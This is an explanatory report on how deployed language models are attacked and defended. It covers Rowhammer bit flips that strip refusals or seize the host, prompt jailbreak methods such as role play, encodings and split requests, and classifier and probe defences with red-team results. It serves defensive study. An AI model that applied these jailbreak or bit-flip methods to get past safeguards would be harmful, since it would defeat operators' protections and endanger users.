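# Hardware-level and input-level attacks on deployed AI models, and which defences cover which

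## What can an attacker change in a deployed model, and when does a defence cover it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training, which a company offering the model to the public keeps in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) while it serves requests. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers have two broad ways around that training. A prompt-level jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. A parameter-level attack changes the weights, after which an ordinary question may be enough. One way to change them is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes 1, or a 1 becomes 0, without a legitimate write. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports attacking ten openly available models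 this way in simulation, and five of them through real faults in a GPU's memory, with at most 25 bit flips per model.

Operators can defend a deployed model with error correction in the memory, checks on the weights, filters on incoming requests, and monitors on outgoing text. Each defence works at one place in the system, so whether it helps against an attack depends on where the attack acts.

### The path of one request

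When a customer types a question into a chat service, the service puts its own instructions in front of the question (the system prompt, for example "You are a financial assistant"). Software splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An input filter, which inspects a request before the model answers it, may block the request at this point. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced, this filter is a classifier whose training data come from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

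If the request passes, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, $f_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, where $x_1$ to $x_{i-1}$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Software picks one token, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker. Every round reads the weights from GPU memory. It also uses intermediate results for the earlier tokens, which the service keeps in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, describe how vLLM, a widely used serving program, keeps one physical copy of these results for a system prompt that many requests share.

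An output monitor checks the model's answer, often while the model is still generating it. The 2025 system used a separate classifier that read the answer without the question, and attackers got past it by having the model swap sensitive words for harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both classifiers with one that judges the prompt alone and then checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. Their production version adds a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the guarded model's internal activations as its input. The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stage that includes a separate classifier. It adds little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed, but this also means that a change in the model's weights could alter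 both the answer and the probe's output. A classifier with its own weights avoids that problem, but those weights are also stored in GPU memory, so an attacker might be able to change them too.

A model's habit of declining harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, not in a separate refusal component. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. They then adjust the same weights on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on human ratings of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The habit of refusing comes from these adjustments, and anyone who can write to the weights can, in principle, alter it.

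### Target and route

An attack on a deployed model has a target and a route, which are easily confused. The target is what the attacker changes, such as the prompt, the weights, the cache, or the software around the model. The route is how the attacker reaches it, such as through the public interface, a tampered file, compromised software, or a fault in memory. "Parameter-level" describes an attack's target, while "hardware-assisted" describes its route. A hardware-assisted attack uses a physical weakness of the machine, such as disturbance between memory cells, to change or read data.

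Coalson and colleagues used a hardware attack to change a model's weights. The attack, Rowhammer, flips bits in one row of memory by accessing nearby rows very often. But many parameter-level attacks need no hardware fault. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists "model control" among an attacker's possible capabilities, with public fine-tuning services and openly available weights as examples. It also describes attackers who publish a maliciously built model and wait for developers to adopt it. Backdoors in such a model can survive later fine-tuning and even further safety training.

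Rowhammer attacks can also leave the weights unchanged. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory. This gave them read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. They then altered one branch instruction in a mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of models that ran on it from as much as 80% to zero. They also gained full control of the host computer, even without another customer on the same machine to exploit. Finally, they copied a language model's weights out of memory, which matters because many attacks on weights begin with knowing what the weights are.

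Each defence addresses either the route an attacker uses or the target they change. Error-correcting code (ECC) addresses a route. It adds extra bits that let the memory correct or detect some bit flips, whether they occur in weights, cache or page tables. It does not help against a tampered model file, because the machine computes valid check bits for the bad weights as it loads them. A weight integrity check addresses a target by testing that the weights in use are those the operator approved. It can catch a changed weight whatever the route, provided that it runs after the change. It would not have detected the library attack, and it would also pass a backdoored model that the operator had approved without knowing about the backdoor.

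### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A change of 25 bits among billions of weights sounds too small to matter. Whether it matters depends on which bits they are. Large models commonly store each weight in half precision, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the mantissa, so that apart from a few special cases

$$w = \pm\, m \times 2^{e}, \qquad 1 \le m < 2 .$$

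Coalson and colleagues give the example of a weight of $-0.1094$, which is $-1.75 \times 2^{-4}$. Flipping one mantissa bit changes it to $-1.875 \times 2^{-4}$, or about $-0.117$, which will hardly affect the model. But if the top exponent bit is flipped, the weight becomes $-1.75 \times 2^{12}$, or $-7168$. The format adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so $-4$ is stored as 11, or 01011 in binary. Changing the leading 0 to a 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536.

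The size of the change depends on the number format. The bfloat16 format also has 16 bits but gives 8 of them to the exponent, so the same flip turns $-0.1094$ into roughly $-3.7 \times 10^{37}$. Some flips don't produce a usable number. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 in the 32-bit format fills the exponent with ones, a pattern that the standard reserves for infinity and invalid results. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result of this flip as about $3.1 \times 10^{38}$, which appears to be a mistake. In eight-bit integers, which are common on phones and other small devices, flipping the top bit changes the value by only half the available range. A large jump is not necessarily the best choice for an attacker, because a wildly wrong weight can make the model produce gibberish, which the operator will notice and fix by reloading the model.

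### What each attacker needs

A prompt-level jailbreak needs an account with the service and some patience. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access: full knowledge of the model and its internal states, queries that return the model's scores for each possible token, and queries that return only text. The last level is what any customer has, and it is enough for a person who rewrites a request until it works. How long that takes depends on the filters. Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that drew reasonably detailed answers to all eight of their forbidden questions. Against the older pair of classifiers the testers found four, after 27 hours of work on average by their own reports. Against the classifier that reads prompt and answer together they found one, which took 100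 hours. (One case is thin evidence for a fourfold increase, and the testers put fewer queries to the newer system.)

An attacker needs much more to flip bits in the weights. In the attack by Coalson and colleagues, the attacker runs a program with ordinary user rights on the same GPU as the victim's model, the GPU switches between tenants in short time slices, and ECC is off. Turning ECC on is less reassuring since *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated working exploits with it on, though they targeted page tables. The attacker also has to know which bits to flip. A plain search for 25 bits in a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 177 days on one GPU. Shortcuts reduce that to about 9 days, and the attacker can do the search before sharing a machine with the victim.

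The search normally requires the exact weights, an assumption that *TFL* (2026) and *SilentStriker* (2025), two other bit-flip attacks on language models, also make. This is realistic for services built on open models. The requirement can also be relaxed a little. Coalson and colleagues took bit positions found on one model and flipped them in a related model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. When the two models differed only in their last stage of alignment, the ASR was 70%, compared with 87% for bits chosen on the target itself. When they shared architecture and initial training, it was 49%. For two more distant pairs it was 19.5% and 16.4%, little above the 18.2% and 13.8% of requests that the target models answered before any bits were flipped.

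| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Who feels it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level jailbreak | Public interface | Text answers suffice | One conversation, repeatable until the operator blocks the method |
| Bit flips in the weights (Coalson and colleagues) | Own program on the same GPU | Weights of the target or a close relative | Every user, until a complete reload |
| Malicious model file (Vassilev and colleagues) | A developer who adopts the file | The attacker built the model | Every user, and a reload brings the fault back |
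| Altered library code (Lin and colleagues, *GPUBreach*) | Own program on the GPU | GPU type and memory layout | Any model that runs the altered code, while it stays in memory |
| Bit flip in a shared KV cache (Yamamoto and Matsuura; simulated faults only) | Own program on the same GPU | Location of the cached block, which the simulation takes as given | Requests with the same opening text, while the block stays cached |

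The last column shows why an attacker might choose the harder attack. Someone who only wants forbidden answers from an open model can download it and remove its refusals on their own computer. Tampering with a deployed copy makes sense for someone who wants to reach other people's conversations or damage the service that hosts them.

### Four meanings of coverage

The claim that a defence covers an attack can mean any of four things.

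- It *prevents* the attack if the change never takes effect. An input filter does this when it turns a jailbreak away, and so does memory that corrects a flipped bit before a program reads it.
- It *detects* the attack if it alerts the operator that something has happened.
- It *contains* the attack if it limits the harm, as an output monitor does when it cuts an answer off partway.
- It *repairs* the damage if it restores the approved state, as a reload of the weights from a trusted copy does.

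A defence can do one of these without the others. An operator who reloads the weights every hour limits a bit-flip attack to an hour of conversations but may never learn it happened. A daily check detects the same attack, but possibly after 23 hours of bad answers. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), developers increasingly combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one matters less. This reasoning is sound as long as the layers fail for different reasons. For example, a second prompt filter doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't change the prompt.

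The ASR is the usual measure of prevention, but it can be above zero even without an attack. The ten models in Coalson and colleagues answered between 1.3% and 18.2% of 159 harmful requests before they were attacked. The ASR also depends on the judge. In the same tests, an automatic classifier often counted nonsense as a harmful answer, apparently because the model had not explicitly declined. This inflated the ASR of a cruder attack that had broken the model's ability to write coherently. The ASR is also of little use for measuring attacks with other aims, such as *SilentStriker*, which seeks fluent but wrong answers.

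A low attack success rate (ASR) means even less if the attacker was not trying to beat the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, with ample computing power and human testers, to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions inserted into material that a model reads). They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day should not count as secure.

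The same gap appears when an attacker targets the weights. Coalson and colleagues tested a defence that forces every weight back into its layer's original range before each answer, which should neutralise a jump from $-0.1$ to $-7168$. Across three models, it cut the average ASR from 87% to 10%, about the level of an unmodified model. An attacker who knew about the limit and chose only bit flips that kept weights within it raised the rate back to 70%. The undefended rates come from a simulated attack in which any bit can be flipped. On a real GPU, where few memory cells flip, an attacker would have fewer options for getting around the defence.

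## How do prompt jailbreaks work, and how far do filters around the model stop them?

A prompt-level jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. The model would still refuse the request if asked plainly, so the attacker looks for a form of the request that its refusal training doesn't cover. Operators respond by placing classifiers around the model. There is now a fair amount of public evidence on how well these classifiers work, though most of it comes from the companies that built them.

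### Why trained refusals fail on unusual inputs

*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails, and later papers still use its explanation. One is competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. An attacker might add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer, such as how it should open. The model tends to follow them because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions. It also picks each token based on the earlier ones, so an answer that opens cooperatively is likely to continue that way. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), claiming an educational or research purpose exploits the same conflict by strengthening the model's tendency to be helpful.

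The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns languages, code and ciphers from an enormous body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand some requests that it has never learned to refuse. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the example of encoded text, which a model may be able to read even though its safety training very likely contained nothing encoded that way. Techniques that a model resists individually may also succeed in combination, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data.

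Most known types of jailbreak use one or both of these weaknesses. Some rely on role play or an invented purpose, and some escalate over a long conversation. Others fill a very long prompt with examples of compliance, change the language or encoding, or split a request into parts that look harmless. Attackers also automate the search, using software that tries thousands of variants or a second language model that rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

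Safety-capability parity, a proposed goal discussed in the 2023 survey, means that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Making the model more capable won't achieve this by itself, because a more capable model can also interpret more kinds of disguised requests. Some defences change how the model answers. SafeDecoding adjusts the probabilities of the next token, and Intention Analysis has the model identify the purpose of a request before answering. The defences with the most detailed public test results instead put additional classifiers around the model.

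### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues started with the written list of permitted and forbidden content. Including both kinds teaches a classifier to allow ordinary chemistry homework while blocking advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adding new attacks written by another model. Finally, they fine-tuned two language models on the results.

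The input classifier can stop an attack before the guarded model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block requests that try to set up a code for the reply, because the code could hide harmful content from the output classifier.

The output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$ and a label $y$ that equals 1 if the whole answer is harmful, the researchers minimised

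$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every point in the answer, using binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions. The other term continues to train the classifier on ordinary language modelling, which makes training more stable. How well this contains an attack also depends on the software that cuts off the answer. During the first round of testing, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers, but a bug let up to 128 further tokens through.

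The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues reads the question and answer together. It is meant to catch disguised answers and requests scattered through innocent material. Such disguises also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

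### Probes on the model's own activations

An exchange classifier is itself a language model and has to process everything the guarded model reads and writes. A linear probe avoids nearly all of that work by reusing the guarded model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If $\psi_t$ stands for these numbers at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

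$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training a probe is harder than the formula suggests. The label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token, and many harmful exchanges open harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to be half suspicious of ordinary openings. The researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, to get $\bar z_t$, and weighted the error at each token by

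$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

with $\tau$ set to 1. Errors then count most where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmless opening costs it almost nothing, a confident false alarm costs it a lot, and one odd word isn't enough to set it off.

On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, a probe that used all layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. That was nearly as good as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Combining the probe with this classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. The researchers chose the weighting on the same data they tested on, which makes the result look better than it should, although equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific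 requests.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues for probes on the grounds that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. That may be right, but a fixed set of old prompts is a poor test of it. The results below, from people who attacked a system with a probe in it, are better evidence.

### Thresholds and false refusals

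Every classifier produces a score, and the operator sets the score that triggers a block. A low threshold stops more attacks but also turns away more honest users. In a 2026 post about the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean the harmless or low-risk requests it blocks out of caution. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

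Even a low false-positive rate matters because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it will block 95 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so more than 90% of the blocked requests are harmless. To compare systems fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that each classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

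A two-stage system eases the trade-off, because the first stage only passes suspicious exchanges on and can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. In Anthropic's production version the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the system combines two raw scores,

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}},$$

and blocks if the total is too high. This saves a great deal of computing, but an attack that never arouses the probe's suspicion never reaches the external classifier either.

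### What the tests of 2025 found

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype tuned to prioritise robustness. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy to customers.

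The researchers used a sample of the testers' prompts to see how much each layer contributed. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is low for an undefended model, probably because many testers had reworded the questions so heavily that the model's answers no longer addressed the original questions.

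Anthropic usually quotes the figures from a second version, which was meant for real use and covered only chemical weapons. On synthetic jailbreak prompts, the ASR fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the earlier comparison because the researchers had excluded prompts that didn't work even on a model without safety training. Refusals were more common when the researchers applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, at about 1.74% of traffic.

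The 4.4% ASR was measured on prompts that a program had assembled, so it is weak evidence of how well filters stop a determined person. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a system guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using eight questions on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one with a clear universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one.

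The demo was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator could retrain them and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. Even so, the demo showed that a system with an ASR below 5% can still have a universal jailbreak, and that a few hundred motivated people can find one.

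Sharma and colleagues offer one argument that defenders may not need to block every answer. If a weapons project needs $N$ steps and an attacker gets a detailed answer at each with probability 0.6 (about the rate their most successful tester achieved), the chance of detailed answers at every step is $0.6^N$, or roughly 0.6% for ten steps. They present this only as an illustration. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, and a partial answer may be enough for someone who already knows something about the subject.

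### The systems of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues had paid testers attack four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
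|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair, input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None in the programme; outside experts found some | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the deployable system of 2025. Some of the reduction comes from newer models and better engineering, which helped to lower the overhead before any probe was added.

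The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two with the exchange classifier could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair, which is better evidence that reading question and answer together helps. The comparison is still imperfect because the designs guarded different models and the researchers changed the questions and bounties along the way.

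Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is the only adaptive test of a probe among these results, and the probe performed well. The third row of the table is a reason for caution, because paid testers also failed to find a universal jailbreak for that design, but experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. All of these testers attacked through the prompt, and none changed the guarded model's weights.

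Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% as 87% lower than the original system's, which was 0.38% in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair with current thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so by that comparison the new design cut refusals by about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and some of the requests it flagged may have been genuine attacks.

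OpenAI's latest figures mostly measure the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three kinds of protection against cyber misuse: these refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model (including, since GPT-5.6, classifiers that read activations), and later analysis of logs to find and disrupt abusers. For GPT-6 Astra, the company put most of its new effort into the refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its jailbreak tests run the model without the production classifiers, and that attacker models wrote the fixed prompts specifically to beat GPT models. The two percentages therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 4.4%, and they don't describe the system customers would use.

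The system card also includes a stricter test, in which an automated attacker converses with the model, adjusts its approach, and gets $n$ attempts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt failed independently with probability 0.915, the model would pass a ten-attempt test only about 41% of the time. This isn't a forecast for Astra, because real attempts aren't independent and 91.5% is an average over requests of varying difficulty, but it shows why a refusal rate above 90% can still be weak protection against someone who keeps trying. A related test by the security company Gray Swan used prompt injections and counted an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts worked. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

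Cybersecurity is harder for filters than chemical weapons because security professionals routinely make requests that look like attacks. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and that person's questions can be identical to a criminal's. Anthropic acknowledges that the only difference is who is asking and with what authorisation. A classifier that sees only the conversation cannot verify the user's identity or authorisation. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block such work altogether until it has better ways to restrict access to people it has vetted.

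The company changed what its classifiers block for the later Claude Opus 5. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that they now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same search in compiled programs, and that approved professionals can have further blocks lifted. In *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the share of tasks on one benchmark that triggered the classifiers fell from 42% to 5%. At least part of that drop probably reflects a decision to permit more, so it is not by itself evidence that the classifiers have become better at telling attackers from other users.

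### How much work a universal jailbreak takes

The most useful outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that finding them was taking longer. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 40 times as long with one leading system as with another released six months earlier. The UK government says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

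This comparison covers only two systems in one subject, so it shouldn't be extrapolated. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, attributes the improvement to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers or extra training, and says that more capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. Robustness also varies widely between subjects within a single model, according to the talk, so a model's best-defended subject is a poor guide to the rest. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, a narrow category that its developer had chosen to protect.

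More recent evidence points the same way. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot (reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The team also used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system, which the newspaper agreed not to name, until the model produced instructions for a lethal mixture. Six hours is not long, though the testers were specialists with good tools. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took much longer, at 30 hours, but this comparison can't be used to rank the companies because the tests differed in subject, testers and definition of success.

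Once someone finds a jailbreak, anybody with the recipe can use it until the operator blocks it, so the speed of the response matters as much as the strength of the filter. OpenAI describes a round-the-clock team that responds to jailbreaks, and Anthropic pays outside researchers who report them. Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, in which each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that only reveals what any public scanner would find scores 0, even if it gets past the classifiers in a clever way.

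Filters don't help much once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. A company that serves an open model to customers can still add classifiers. AISI considers open models "particularly hard to safeguard against misuse" and sees more limited progress with them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

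## How can bits be flipped in a GPU's memory, and does error correction prevent it?

Tests of prompt filters rely on the guarded model having the weights its developer trained. An attacker who can flip bits in GPU memory can change those weights without sending the model a prompt. Researchers have been flipping bits in the memory of NVIDIA workstation cards since 2025. Error correction stopped the earlier attacks. It makes the newest one, published in August 2026, far slower, but that attack still took control of a machine with error correction switched on.

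### How reading one row changes another

A GPU keeps its data in DRAM, which stores each bit in a cell as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read even one byte, the chip must activate the whole row, which copies its charges into a buffer shared by all rows in the bank. The charges leak away on their own, so the memory controller refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory.

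Activating a row also disturbs the rows next to it and makes their charge leak faster, which is the effect behind Rowhammer. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed on Intel and AMD computers that a program could corrupt data at nearby addresses by reading one address repeatedly. A cell flips only if it loses enough charge before its next refresh, so an attacker must fit enough activations into one refresh period. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite earlier laboratory measurements that put the minimum at 139,000 activations for DDR3, an older type of computer memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for a low-power type. On the GDDR6 card they attacked, the minimum was about 12,300.

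Only some memory cells are weak enough for an attacker to flip, and each normally flips in only one direction. The attacker has to find weak cells by hammering their own memory, and then get the system to place the target data on one of them.

Memory manufacturers responded to Rowhammer with target row refresh (TRR). The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs have activated often, and refreshes their neighbours ahead of schedule. Because the list is short, an attacker who also accesses many other rows can keep the row used for the attack off it.

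An attacker can make up for a GPU's slow memory by using the thousands of threads it runs in parallel. The memory takes about four times as long to respond as an ordinary processor's, which leaves less time for hammering and was one reason GPUs had looked like harder targets. The other was that NVIDIA doesn't publish how memory addresses correspond to rows.

### What error correction does with one, two and three flips

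NVIDIA's GDDR6 workstation cards offer ECC as an option. Researchers believe it is a SECDED code, which corrects one flipped bit per protected block and detects two.

Take four data bits, 1011, which is the number 11 in binary. The encoder puts them at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. It sets the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 so that the position numbers of all the 1s cancel out under exclusive or (binary addition without carrying). If $c_i$ is the bit at position $i$, that means

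$$s = \bigoplus_{i \le 7,\; c_i = 1} i = 0 .$$

A last check bit, at position 8, makes the total number of 1s even. The stored word is 0110011 0. It has 1s at positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the binary forms of these position numbers cancel under XOR, since $010 \oplus 011 \oplus 110 \oplus 111 = 000$.

When a program reads the word, the memory controller recalculates $s$ and counts the 1s. An odd count indicates a single flip, and $s$ then gives its position.

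| Flipped positions | Word in memory | $s$ | Number of 1s | What the controller does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 0 | 0 | 4, even | Accepts the word | 1011, correct |
| 5 | 0110111 0 | 5 | 5, odd | Flips position 5 back | 1011, correct |
| 5 and 6 | 0110101 0 | 3 | 4, even | Reports an uncorrectable error | None it can trust |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110100 0 | 4 | 3, odd | Flips position 4 and logs a corrected error | 1100, wrong |

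With three flips, the controller finds an odd count and a valid position, as it would after one flip. It flips the bit at position 4, which was correct, and so adds a fourth error. The result passes every check, and the program receives 12 instead of 11. This is silent data corruption, in which a program uses wrong data without an error report. It happens because the closest valid words in this code differ in four positions, so three flips can leave a word one flip away from a different valid word. In longer codes, the controller still reports some triple flips as errors, because the position it calculates doesn't exist.

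NVIDIA doesn't publish the code that its cards use. In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they triggered that every 32 bytes of data have 2 check bytes, one for each 16-byte half. That layout can't be a textbook SECDED code. To protect $k$ data bits, such a code needs $r + 1$ check bits, where

$$2^r \ge k + r + 1 .$$

For 16 bytes, $k$ is 128. Setting $r = 7$ gives 128 on the left and 136 on the right, so $r$ has to be 8 and the code needs 9 check bits, one more than fits in a byte. With only 8, a code could correct every single flip, but it would treat some double flips as single ones and silently corrupt data. NVIDIA's code may do this occasionally, or it may use the 16 check bits in some other way. The researchers saw 94 reported errors and one silent one, so such silent corruption is probably rare.

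### From eight flips to control of the host

The GPUHammer attack produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory that cloud companies also rent out. With error correction (ECC) off, they found eight bit flips across four memory banks.

They then used some of these flips against image classifiers that another program was running on the same card. They couldn't choose which weight to hit, so they tried 50 random placements for each model, which took about half an hour, and reported the worst result. When a weak cell held the top exponent bit of a half-precision weight, one flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80% to less than 0.1%. Two other flips hit the mantissa and lowered its accuracy by no more than 0.02 percentage points. None of the eight flips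 hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models in that format weren't seriously damaged.

The attack depended on ECC being off, on the two programs taking turns on the card while their data stayed in memory, and on a popular memory manager immediately giving the victim whatever memory the attacker had just released. Wrecking a classifier is also fairly easy because changing any one of very many weights will do it, whereas removing a language model's refusals requires flipping particular bits.

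Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach among them, targeted the GPU's page tables instead. One suitable flip in the attacker's own table was enough, so the attacker no longer needed weak memory cells where a victim's weights were stored. All three then moved from the GPU's memory to the host computer. A GPU can read and write the host's memory directly, and an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts each device to the areas the operating system has assigned to it. The three attacks dealt with the IOMMU in different ways.

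Two attacks, *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) and GeForge (a separate team), needed the IOMMU to be off. This is the default firmware setting, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GDDRHammer gained read and write access to all of the host's memory, and GeForge opened a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. Positive Technologies' *Rowhammer vs. Nvidia GPUs* reports that GeForge also produced up to 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

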